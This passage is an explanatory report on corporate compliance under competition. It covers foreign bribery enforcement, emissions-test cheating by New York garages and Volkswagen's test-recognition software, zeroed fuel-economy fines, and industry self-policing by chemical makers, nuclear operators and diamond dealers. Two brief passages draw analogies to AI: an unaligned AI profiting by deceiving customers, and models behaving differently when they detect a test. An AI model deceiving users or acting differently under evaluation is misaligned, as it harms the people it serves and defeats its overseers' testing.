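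Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) looked for the same pattern worldwide in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. To avoid making strict countries look corrupt, they left out cases that first emerged in the bribing company's own country. The remaining 658 cases came to light in the country where the company paid the bribe or in a third country, most often the United States.

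They then compared countries that had entered the third round of reviews with countries that had not. Six years after a country entered, its companies were involved in about one fewer bribery case a year, relative to companies from other countries. That difference is 135% of the average before the reviews, 0.74 cases a year. Bribery cannot fall by more than 100%, so part of the difference probably came from an increase among the other companies.

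To separate the two effects, Crippa and colleagues used trade data to measure how closely companies competed in each foreign market. They assumed that any reduction in bribery was genuine compliance where companies from reviewed countries faced little competition from the rest. They estimated this reduction at 0.0007 cases a year for each pair of countries, or about one case a year for every 1,400 pairs. In the third of markets with the most competition, the gap grew by 0.002 cases. Subtracting 0.0007 leaves 0.0013, which they attributed to increased bribery by the other companies. By this estimate, that leakage was nearly twice as large as the reduction.

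The subtraction assumes that companies from reviewed countries reduced bribery equally everywhere. If they cut back more in competitive markets, perhaps because they gave up on contracts they could not win honestly, the leakage estimate is too high. Bribery through consultants may also be harder to detect, which would make the compliance estimate too high. Even so, the evidence for leakage is stronger than when it came from Vietnam alone.

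An unaligned AI could benefit in the same way as the company outside the Convention. If most AI systems refuse to deceive customers, an AI that deceives them may earn more from doing so, because fewer of its competitors do the same.

### Honest companies after the Convention

A wider ban reduced honest companies' disadvantage but did not remove it. Paulus, Baxa and Michalikova (2020) studied trade between 132 countries and found that enforcing the Convention significantly lowers a country's exports to more corrupt markets. The effect was strongest for goods that differ between suppliers. An official choosing between dissimilar machines can probably pass off a bribed choice as a preference more easily than one buying wheat at the market price.

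In separate research on foreign investment, Lorenzo Crippa found that shared rules do not necessarily harm the companies they bind. Crippa argued that the rules discourage investment in extremely corrupt countries but encourage it in moderately corrupt ones. The law can help a company when an official asks for a bribe, because a manager who would go to prison at home for paying has a believable reason to refuse, and an official who wants the investment may drop the demand.

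Bribery was still profitable for many of the companies that did it. In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined all 143 American enforcement actions for foreign bribery against publicly traded companies. Most of the companies had not also committed accounting fraud, and for these, the projects they won through bribery were worth undertaking on average even after regulatory penalties. A company deciding whether to bribe faced a lower expected penalty, because it might not be caught. Many companies therefore had no financial reason to stop. Fear of prison or of damage to their reputation may explain why some did.

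American business remained divided about the Act. The Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016) notes that some corporations had helped to build the international system, but many thought the Act too broad and too vague. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt (2012) wrote that part of the business community objected when American authorities began to enforce it aggressively. The old complaint that nobody policed foreign rivals had become weaker, but companies now had to worry much more about being prosecuted themselves.

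### The pause of 2025

In February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the Act, arguing that it made American companies less competitive. The order stopped most new investigations for 180 days while the department rewrote its guidelines. Crippa and colleagues objected that the way to reduce bribery was to bring more countries into the Convention and make sure all of them enforced it.

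The department published the new guidelines in June 2025. Prosecutors could open cases again, but they were to concentrate on bribery that involved drug cartels, threatened national security or took business from identifiable American companies. They were to leave routine local business practices alone. Prosecutors can apply the priority on lost business to foreign companies that bribe, which would help with the disadvantage that American companies had complained about since 1977.

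Prosecutors dropped some cases and continued others. In April 2025 they dropped their case against two former executives of Cognizant, a technology services company, whom they had accused of authorising a bribe in India. In November the Guatemalan subsidiary of Millicom, a telecoms group, agreed to pay more than $100 million to settle a bribery case that involved drug money.

Prosecutors in other countries did not follow the American pause. In March 2025 the authorities in Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint task force on international corruption. British law holds companies, including many foreign ones that do business in Britain, responsible for failing to prevent bribery unless they can show that they had adequate procedures in place. A multinational that abandoned its compliance programme (its training, checks on agents and internal investigations) would therefore give up its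 main defence in Britain.

Companies also had to consider future American governments, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge under the Act's bribery provisions. A company that paid a bribe in 2025 could be prosecuted until 2030, after a new president takes office in January 2029. Suppose a bribe would earn 3 million and the penalty would be 40 million. If the chance of punishment was 10% before the pause, the expected penalty was 4 million. If the pause cut that chance only to 8%, because later American governments and foreign prosecutors could still act, the expected penalty would be 3.2 million and the bribe would still not be worth paying. At 7%, the expected penalty would be 2.8 million, less than the bribe would earn.

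Lawyers commonly advised companies to keep their programmes for these reasons. It is harder to tell how seriously companies have taken the advice. Crippa and colleagues note that a company may adopt an anti-corruption plan to reduce its punishment if caught, without acting on the plan. After the pause, a company could keep its plan but watch its agents less closely.

It will take years to find out whether American companies have started to bribe more. When countries tightened enforcement in the 2010s, Crippa and colleagues found a consistent relative fall in bribery cases only about four years after a country entered the third round. Investigations are slow and companies take time to change, so an increase that began in 2025 may not show up in the records until the end of the decade.

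## Vehicle emissions: an enforcer that can be deceived or bought

Bribery is hard to police because both sides hide the payment. Car exhaust should be easier to police, because an inspector can measure it against a legal limit. But the limit has little effect if the test is unreliable or violations carry no penalty. American garages have passed cars that should have failed, and Volkswagen programmed its cars to run cleanly only during official tests. In 2025 Congress ended fines for carmakers that miss the national fuel-economy standard.

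### Garages that test their customers' cars

Many American states require drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, and most of them license private garages to do it. New York also fixes the price, which was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere when Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied the system in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013).

The fee is small compared with what a garage can earn by repairing the same customer's car. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year, and about half of that was typically gross profit. Owners whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return to that garage the next year. They could also have a failed car retested at another garage, so the first garage might not get the repair work. Passing a dirty car therefore pleased the customer and helped the garage keep their business,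 but exposed people nearby to the pollution.

Bennett and colleagues obtained the records of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The records do not show which tests were honest, so the researchers inferred leniency from pass rates. Cars of the same make, model, age and mileage, tested in the same area, should pass about equally often at any garage. The researchers checked whether garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, passed cars more often than these factors predicted.

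Each additional nearby rival raised a garage's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since only about 7% of cars fail, this amounts to a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise fail. The first rival had roughly three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had about six rivals nearby. The researchers estimated that, over the four years, competition between neighbouring garages led them to pass at least 39,000 cars that should have failed.

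Those cars could add a lot of pollution, because the dirtiest 1% of cars produce about a fifth of all emissions. If every wrongly passed car were that dirty, the 39,000 would pollute as much as 780,000 average cars. That figure is probably too high, since about 7% of cars fail, so most failing cars cannot be among the worst 1%.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove that competition caused the leniency. Garages may cluster where cars are in better condition for reasons the records miss. But several comparisons make other explanations less likely. For example, they identified 442 garages run by police departments, universities, utilities and similar organisations that tested only their own vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages did not rise when there were more garages nearby.

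The effect of competition also depended on the car's age. Cars built since 1996 have a computer that records faults in the emissions system. A mechanic can erase the record before the test, but the computer then shows that it has not finished checking the car. New York allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to take the test with two checks unfinished, and newer cars with only one, which made it harder to cheat this way with the newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Differences between neighbourhoods could explain this only if they affected 2000 models but not 2001 models.

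Garages that had opened within the past year responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established garages did. The new garages could not attract customers by charging less, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year. Dewatripont and Tirole expected competition to do harm in this kind of market, where the price is fixed and customers like the misconduct.

Competition also made strict garages less common. Among garages with no rival nearby, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one. The difference is modest, so most strict garages survived. The effect of an extra nearby rival is also small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies of the older tailpipe test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Even a garage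 with no rival on its block faces some competition, because its customers can drive a few miles to another.

In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, visiting every garage at least once. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The threat of losing a licence still did not outweigh the business that lenient garages could gain, at least where the test was easy to manipulate.

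### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

Carmakers have to show that a new model meets emissions limits before they can sell it. In the official laboratory test, the car sits on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Using the same pattern every time lets regulators compare models, but it also makes the test easy to recognise.

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, including Audis and Porsches, and about 11 million worldwide.

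American regulators tested the cars but did not discover this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on ordinary roads. It expected diesels sold under strict American limits to be clean, which would have helped it argue for stricter rules in Europe. In 2013 the engineers tested three cars with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly met it.

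California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then questioned Volkswagen. The company blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a repair, but California retested them and found that the gap remained. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the federal agency refused to approve its 2016 diesels. The first affected cars sold in the United States were from model year 2009, so the software had gone undetected for more than six years.

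In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, about $7,300 in total for each affected car it had sold there. A separate settlement, worth up to $14.7 billion, paid mainly for buying cars back and compensating their owners. American courts also sent an engineer and a manager to prison.

Prosecutors in Germany, where Volkswagen is based, ordered the company to pay €1 billion in 2018, about €90 for each affected car sold worldwide. German law limited the fine itself to €5 million, and the other €995 million was meant to take back the company's estimated gain. Taking back only the gain does not deter a company that thinks it might not be caught.

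Criminal cases against individuals took much longer. In May 2025, almost ten years after the company's admission, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced two to prison and gave the others suspended sentences. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time of the scandal, had opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks, after he had an accident at home.

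The deception has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, but it may have looked like a good investment in advance. If managers had expected exposure to cost €30 billion and put its chance at 5%, the expected penalty would have been €1.5 billion, or about €140 a car. Equipment that kept the exhaust clean on the road might well have cost more.

### What happened to rivals and customers

Exposing a cheat can hurt honest competitors. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, found that the Volkswagen scandal cut the annual American sales of other German carmakers by 34.6%, even though some customers presumably left Volkswagen for other brands. They combined a model of how people choose cars with a comparison of sales before and after the scandal. They estimated that customers valued a car from one of these companies at $2,057 less than they otherwise would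 have.

In an earlier version of the study, the loss was about 105,000 cars worth $5.2 billion. Most of it came from damage to the reputation of German carmakers, and some from a general move away from diesel. Customers who left Volkswagen for other German brands offset only part of the loss. BMW was among the companies that lost sales, even though its X5 had done well in emissions tests on the road.

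Not all the other companies were innocent. Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that its own diesels contained illegal software. Customers who distrusted all German diesels were partly right, but they could not tell which companies deserved their distrust. When customers judge a company by its rivals' conduct, it has a reason to check on those rivals. It may also have less reason to be honest, since honesty will not fully protect its sales if a rival is caught.

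Customers do not always lose when a carmaker cheats. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied official carbon dioxide ratings in the European Union. A carmaker can improve a car's rating by making the car more efficient, or by preparing it to do better in the test but no better on the road. Reynaert and Sallee call the second method gaming, and found startling increases in it.

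Gaming the test misleads buyers about how much fuel a car will use, so some choose the wrong car. It also saves the carmaker money, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers. Suppose a real improvement would add €1,000 to the price of a car and save €700 in fuel. If the carmaker games the test instead and charges €1,000 less, the buyer is €300 better off, despite not getting the expected fuel saving. Reynaert and Sallee found that over a wide range of assumptions the effect on prices is much larger than the harm from misleading buyers.

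Their result depends on a standard strict enough to require improvements that cost more than they are worth to the buyer. Governments set such standards because lower emissions benefit other people. Those people lose when carmakers game the test, so buyers may have little reason to punish the gaming even after they find out about it.

A strict standard also makes cheating more tempting. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that it roughly triples what a single carmaker gains by gaming the test when all the others are honest. A better rating helps to sell cars even without the standard, and with it, the rating also saves the carmaker the cost of complying. A government that tightens a limit without improving the test therefore puts honest companies at a greater disadvantage.

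### Better tests and independent inspectors

American penalties were large enough to deter a carmaker that expected to be caught, but Volkswagen kept cheating because its cars could recognise the test. Regulators can prevent this by testing cars at times and in ways the carmaker does not expect, or by measuring emissions from the cars it sells to the public. Since 2017 the European Union has required new models to pass a test on public roads, with portable equipment like that used in West Virginia. The route and traffic vary, which makes the test harder to recognise. AI developers face a similar difficulty with models that behave differently when they detect a test.

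Undercover audits work on garages because a mechanic cannot tell the auditor's car from a customer's. In a 2001 audit in Salt Lake City, nearly 10% of garages openly tested one car in place of another. Tightening the test also helped in New York, but some mechanics adapted by connecting the testing equipment to a clean car of the same model. Inspectors in Atlanta used the same method to pass 1,400 faulty cars in five months.

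Even a good test can fail if the inspector depends on the people being inspected. New York's drivers could choose their garage, and before the scandal European carmakers had a similar choice. They paid the laboratory that tested a new model and could apply for approval in any member country, and that approval was valid across the Union. A country or laboratory known to be strict risked losing the work to another.

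A government could run the testing stations itself, as some American states do, or license only one garage in an area. Bennett and colleagues suggested that fewer firms and higher prices may be better than competition in such markets. A monopoly garage can still be lazy or corrupt, but it doesn't lose customers by failing their cars.

The West Virginia engineers were useful partly because they didn't depend on Volkswagen or the agencies that had approved its cars. They could also get the cars easily, and anyone with the right equipment could have repeated their work. But outsiders need an enforcer who will act on what they find. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, but European governments did not use the finding to investigate Volkswagen.

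### A fuel-economy standard without a fine

Congress created American fuel-economy standards in 1975, after an oil shortage. They apply to the average fuel economy of the vehicles a company sells, so a carmaker can offset an inefficient truck with an efficient car. Under an older version of the U.S. Code, a carmaker that missed the standard owed $5 per car it had made for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short. Regulators later raised the rate for inflation.

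At the original rate, a company that fell two miles per gallon short owed $100 a car. If meeting the standard would have cost it $300 a car, paying the fine was cheaper. Some companies paid because their less efficient vehicles earned enough profit to cover the fine, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. CarSifu's *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* reported that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Dodge, paid $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020 after nearly $400 million for earlier years, and that General Motors paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017. The fines reduced these companies' advantage over companies that met the standard, but did not stop them from breaking it.

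On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that cut the penalty rate to zero. The current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Civil penalties*, makes a carmaker liable for "$0.00 multiplied by each .1 of a mile a gallon" of shortfall. The law also covers earlier model years for which the government had not yet sent a penalty notice. Regulators told carmakers that they would owe no fines for model years 2022 onward. Ford, General Motors and Stellantis were likely to gain most, according to The Detroit News' *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022* (2025). Companies that had spent money to meet the standard in those years got nothing back.

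Missing the standard is still illegal. In *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, the law firm Sidley reminded carmakers that they must still report their fuel economy and can face large fines for false reports. It added that many public companies have policies requiring them to obey the law, and that carmakers would want to consider whether to keep meeting the standard anyway.

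Companies that beat the standard also lost income. They had sold credits to companies that missed it, and nobody would pay more for a credit than the fine it avoids. Makers of electric cars had been the main sellers. With the fine at zero, a credit has little value except to a company that expects Congress to bring the fine back or wants to obey the law for its own sake. Fuel-economy credits earned from model year 2028 onward will not be tradable (National Law Review, *A New Road Ahead*, 2026).

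That change is part of a rule published in September 2026, which also lowers the average fuel economy required of new vehicles in model year 2031 from 49.3 miles per gallon to about 34.9. The government argues that the old standard made cars too expensive. It expects the new one to save about $1,289 a vehicle in compliance costs but add more than $1,600 in fuel costs over the vehicle's life, according to AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026). On those figures the buyer loses, unlike the typical buyer in Reynaert and Sallee's study.

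Carmakers have mostly welcomed the looser rules. Their trade group, whose members include General Motors, Toyota, Ford and Volkswagen, supported the government in court when California and other states sued. Unlike the companies that found bribes awkward to defend in public, carmakers could openly argue for cheaper cars. Removing the fine also put them all under the same lenient rule.

Their investment plans have changed too. In October 2025 General Motors announced a $1.6 billion charge for cutting back its electric car business, and in December Ford announced charges of $19.5 billion, mostly for the same reason. The missing fine only partly explains these cutbacks, because Congress had also ended a tax credit for electric car buyers and demand for Ford's electric models had been disappointing. The government has since repealed limits on greenhouse gases from exhausts as well. It projects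 that the new fuel-economy rule will save General Motors $20.4 billion by 2031, Stellantis $6.6 billion and Ford $5.8 billion, according to SlashGear's *GM Could Be The Biggest Winner Of US Emissions Rules Rollback* (2026). Nobody yet knows how much of any savings will reach customers.

Carmakers still have some reasons to make efficient cars. Petrol cost close to $4.50 a gallon in late September 2026, so buyers save money by using less. Sue Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, told NPR that looser rules would give American carmakers less practice in making the cars that other countries will want (*The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars*, 2026).

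NPR also noted that a future president could change the rules again. A new administration could raise the standard, but only Congress could restore the fine for missing it, because Congress set the maximum at zero. Removing the fine goes further than the 2025 pause in bribery enforcement, which left companies open to later prosecution.

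## Private policing: chemical makers, nuclear operators and diamond dealers

Where governments cannot or will not enforce a standard, firms in an industry sometimes try to enforce it on one another. They know the work better than outsiders, and they often suffer when a rival misbehaves, as BMW did when Volkswagen cheated. American chemical makers, nuclear power companies and diamond dealers have all set up such arrangements. The chemical makers had almost no way to punish a member, the nuclear companies had the backing of a government regulator, and the diamond dealers relied mainly on refusing to trade with cheats.

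### Chemical makers after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people polled did not distinguish one company from another.

The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 practices in areas such as pollution, safety and emergency planning. The codes specified what companies had to organise but let them choose their own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their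 size, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

Members assessed their own progress each year in a report signed by their chief executive. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the study it had never expelled a member for this, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can act together against one of their number.

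A programme like this might still work, because executives may be ashamed to lag behind their peers and companies may learn better methods from each other. But it may also attract dirty companies, which can take credit for the others' efforts if outsiders cannot tell the members apart.

King and Lenox tested these possibilities with the emissions reports that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

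The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that didn't, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This gap disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but neither analysis showed any benefit from membership. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than they had before. Non-members did improve faster, perhaps because the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

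The study could have made the programme look worse than it was. A company may join because it expects difficulty in reducing its pollution, in which case joining would not have caused its poor results. Controlling for lasting differences between companies reduces this problem, but the estimate then depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying, such as conditions at the company's other plants. For example, if local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant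 in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nobody has pressed that plant to change.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The size of the increase is doubtful. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working version of the study that covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average and increases of 7–9% in only some of its tests. The study's method also assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. But both versions agree with King and Lenox that members did not cut pollution more than other companies.

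### Accidents and outside auditors

Responsible Care did better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents for every 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

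A company has more to gain from preventing accidents than pollution, because an explosion destroys its equipment and injures its workers, while its emissions mostly harm other people. Membership may therefore have helped companies do what they already wanted to do. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant effect on accidents between 1995 and 2010, so the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or non-members may have caught up.

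The same paper describes attempts to check whether members were keeping their promises. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Fewer than 20 answered all nine. In 1996 the association began sending people from other member companies to review each company's procedures. When the campaigners repeated their experiment in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

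From 2005, the association required every member to have its management practices certified by independent auditors, with renewal every three years. This addressed the most obvious weakness in the original programme, but it made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small improvement.

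Audits may have changed little because auditors checked that a company had a system for managing pollution, and a company with such a system can still pollute. By 2002, government rules also covered many of the programme's requirements, so members that followed the codes were often doing no more than the law required. Outside audits seem to have worked better elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite two studies which found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, reduced pollution more than other plants. But certification is voluntary, and companies already planning to improve may be the most likely to apply.

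According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo outside audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The council does not give figures for companies outside the programme, so readers cannot tell from its report how much of the reduction is due to membership.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

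In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that complying with government rules was not enough and that the industry should set and police higher standards itself. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, that year. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it.

Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because the companies believed that another accident at any plant could ruin all of them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the other reactor operators must also contribute if damages from a nuclear accident exceed the plant's own insurance.

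INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experts from other power companies, who inspect how the staff run the plant and take useful ideas home. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* describes INPO president Jim Ellis explaining the system in 2010 to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The chief executive personally receives the results, which can be painful to hear. INPO also gives each plant a numerical rating, which the industry's mutual insurer considers when setting the plant's premium. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems.

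Rees described meetings at which the chief executives learned how one another's plants had performed. The head of a badly run plant had to face other executives whose companies could be ruined by an accident there. That was stronger pressure than a chemical company felt when reporting on its own progress.

INPO keeps its reports from the public, which may make plant staff more willing to admit mistakes but also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can see the reports, under unusual conditions. According to the General Accounting Office's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations but could not keep copies or use them as grounds for regulatory action. They also had to make sure that the company had told the NRC about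 every significant safety problem INPO had found.

INPO had no legal power, but its members knew that the NRC could discover a serious problem if they ignored INPO. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but it objected that in about 12 cases over two years the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

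American reactors improved greatly after INPO was founded. A typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. These figures do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC and the companies were also making changes. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the power companies' own staff. The absence of another meltdown is also weak evidence of INPO's effect, since meltdowns are rare anyway.

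Some of the improvement also paid for itself. Place told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. As with accidents in the chemical industry, companies had a reason to take advice that would save them money. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, add that government regulation reduced competition between power companies. A utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival.

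### What happened at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO could do when a company would not listen. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that an INPO study in December 1985 found the plant's performance still declining. INPO identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, and found some operators reading unauthorised material at work.

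In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, that standards there were "unacceptably low". He warned that poor control of radiation might spread contamination outside the site. The company did not correct the problems, and INPO could not force it to.

On 31 March 1987, more than a year after Pate's letter, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because of operator misconduct, including sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company again, far more harshly, in a report that called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Pate added that the "grossly unprofessional behavior" of many shift workers reflected a major breakdown in management. Three Mile Island Alert (2019) notes that the company's president resigned in February 1988, after that report.

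The NRC had the enforcement power that INPO lacked. King and Lenox found that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But the NRC had inspectors at Peach Bottom and had still allowed the plant to keep running. INPO's report put pressure on the company's leaders after the Peach Bottom shutdown, when they were trying to show that they could run the plant safely. Peer pressure might therefore add to regulation, even if it could not replace it.

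### Reactor companies that may not join

Dozens of firms, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build small or novel reactors in the United States, and they may soon test how much INPO depends on the old industry's structure. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that only one of nine companies in a government programme to test advanced reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

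The newcomers have not seen how INPO's methods improve reliability, and some may regard membership as a cost that a rival can avoid. They may also have less to fear from damage to the industry's reputation, as many have not yet built a reactor. Insurers could put pressure on them later, since insurers use INPO's practices as a reference when deciding whether to cover a plant and what to charge. Devanney, a blogger and strong critic of the NRC, argues that an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

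The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified many of the planned changes by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture, and he describes INPO's reviews as much more intrusive than the NRC's. But Peach Bottom improved only after the NRC intervened. If the NRC relies more on INPO and some new companies don't join, those companies may face less scrutiny from both.

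### Diamond dealers without courts

Diamond dealers are better evidence that a market can enforce its own standards. Lisa Bernstein, a legal scholar, studied New York's dealers in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). They often sold stones on credit with only a spoken agreement, and a dealer might hand over a packet worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and wait weeks for payment.

Members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators. The club could fine or expel a member who went to court instead. The arbitrators were also dealers, so they understood the customs of the trade and could judge a stone's quality. The club kept the decision private if the loser paid. Otherwise, it displayed his name and photograph and informed diamond exchanges in other countries. Other dealers would then be unwilling to give him credit, which made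 it very hard for him to stay in business.

The ordinary courts offered little protection. Lawsuits were slow, and a dealer who had missed a sale because a stone arrived late could rarely prove what he had lost. Barak Richman, who later studied the same market, emphasised how easy diamonds are to hide, carry abroad and sell. A dealer who disappears with a packet leaves nothing behind for a court to seize.

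A dealer gains by paying for stones he holds on credit only if his future in the trade is worth more to him than the stones. Suppose he holds $500,000 worth and earns $60,000 a year more in the trade than he could elsewhere. If he discounts future income at 10% a year, that extra income is worth $600,000 today if it continues indefinitely, so he does better to pay. If he plans to retire in ten years, it is worth only about $369,000, and he would gain by running off with the stones.

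Family businesses help solve this problem, because a dealer who wants his children to inherit the firm has a reason to protect its reputation after he retires. Many of New York's dealers and brokers also belonged to close Orthodox Jewish communities, where a cheat could lose his neighbours' respect as well as his income. The group was small enough for news to spread, and newcomers needed people to vouch for them. In a larger market open to anyone, a cheat could keep finding victims who had not heard of him.

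New York courts could enforce an arbitrator's award, and the police could arrest a thief. But the dealers seldom needed the courts, and an award is of little use against someone who has disappeared with the stones. Fear of losing future business therefore seems to explain most of their honesty.

The trade's profits helped. For much of the twentieth century De Beers controlled most of the world's supply of rough diamonds and supported prices by limiting sales. It chose its buyers and could stop supplying any who displeased it. This power was private, but few competitive markets have a company with that much control.

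The system also protected only the people inside it. A dealer who received a bad cheque knew immediately and could warn the rest of the club. In the 1990s rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars with diamonds. Dealers could buy these stones without cheating one another, and the victims of the wars could not complain to the club. It took an agreement involving governments, the Kimberley Process, to introduce certificates for rough diamonds in 2003.

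Even among dealers, the arrangement has weakened. Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) describes how trust in the New York trade broke down as the market became more global, more dealers joined from outside the old networks, and profits came under pressure. If the dealer in the example earned only $40,000 a year more by staying in the trade, his future there would be worth $400,000, less than the stones he is holding. Competition has the same effect in Thanassoulis's model, where shrinking profits made a regulator's fine less of a deterrent.

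### What replaced the state and what relied on it

Loss of future business replaced the courts in the diamond trade because the person who was cheated also decided whether to trade again. This condition doesn't hold for pollution, because customers of a dirty chemical plant get the same product as they would from a clean one, and the people who breathe the fumes may never have been customers.

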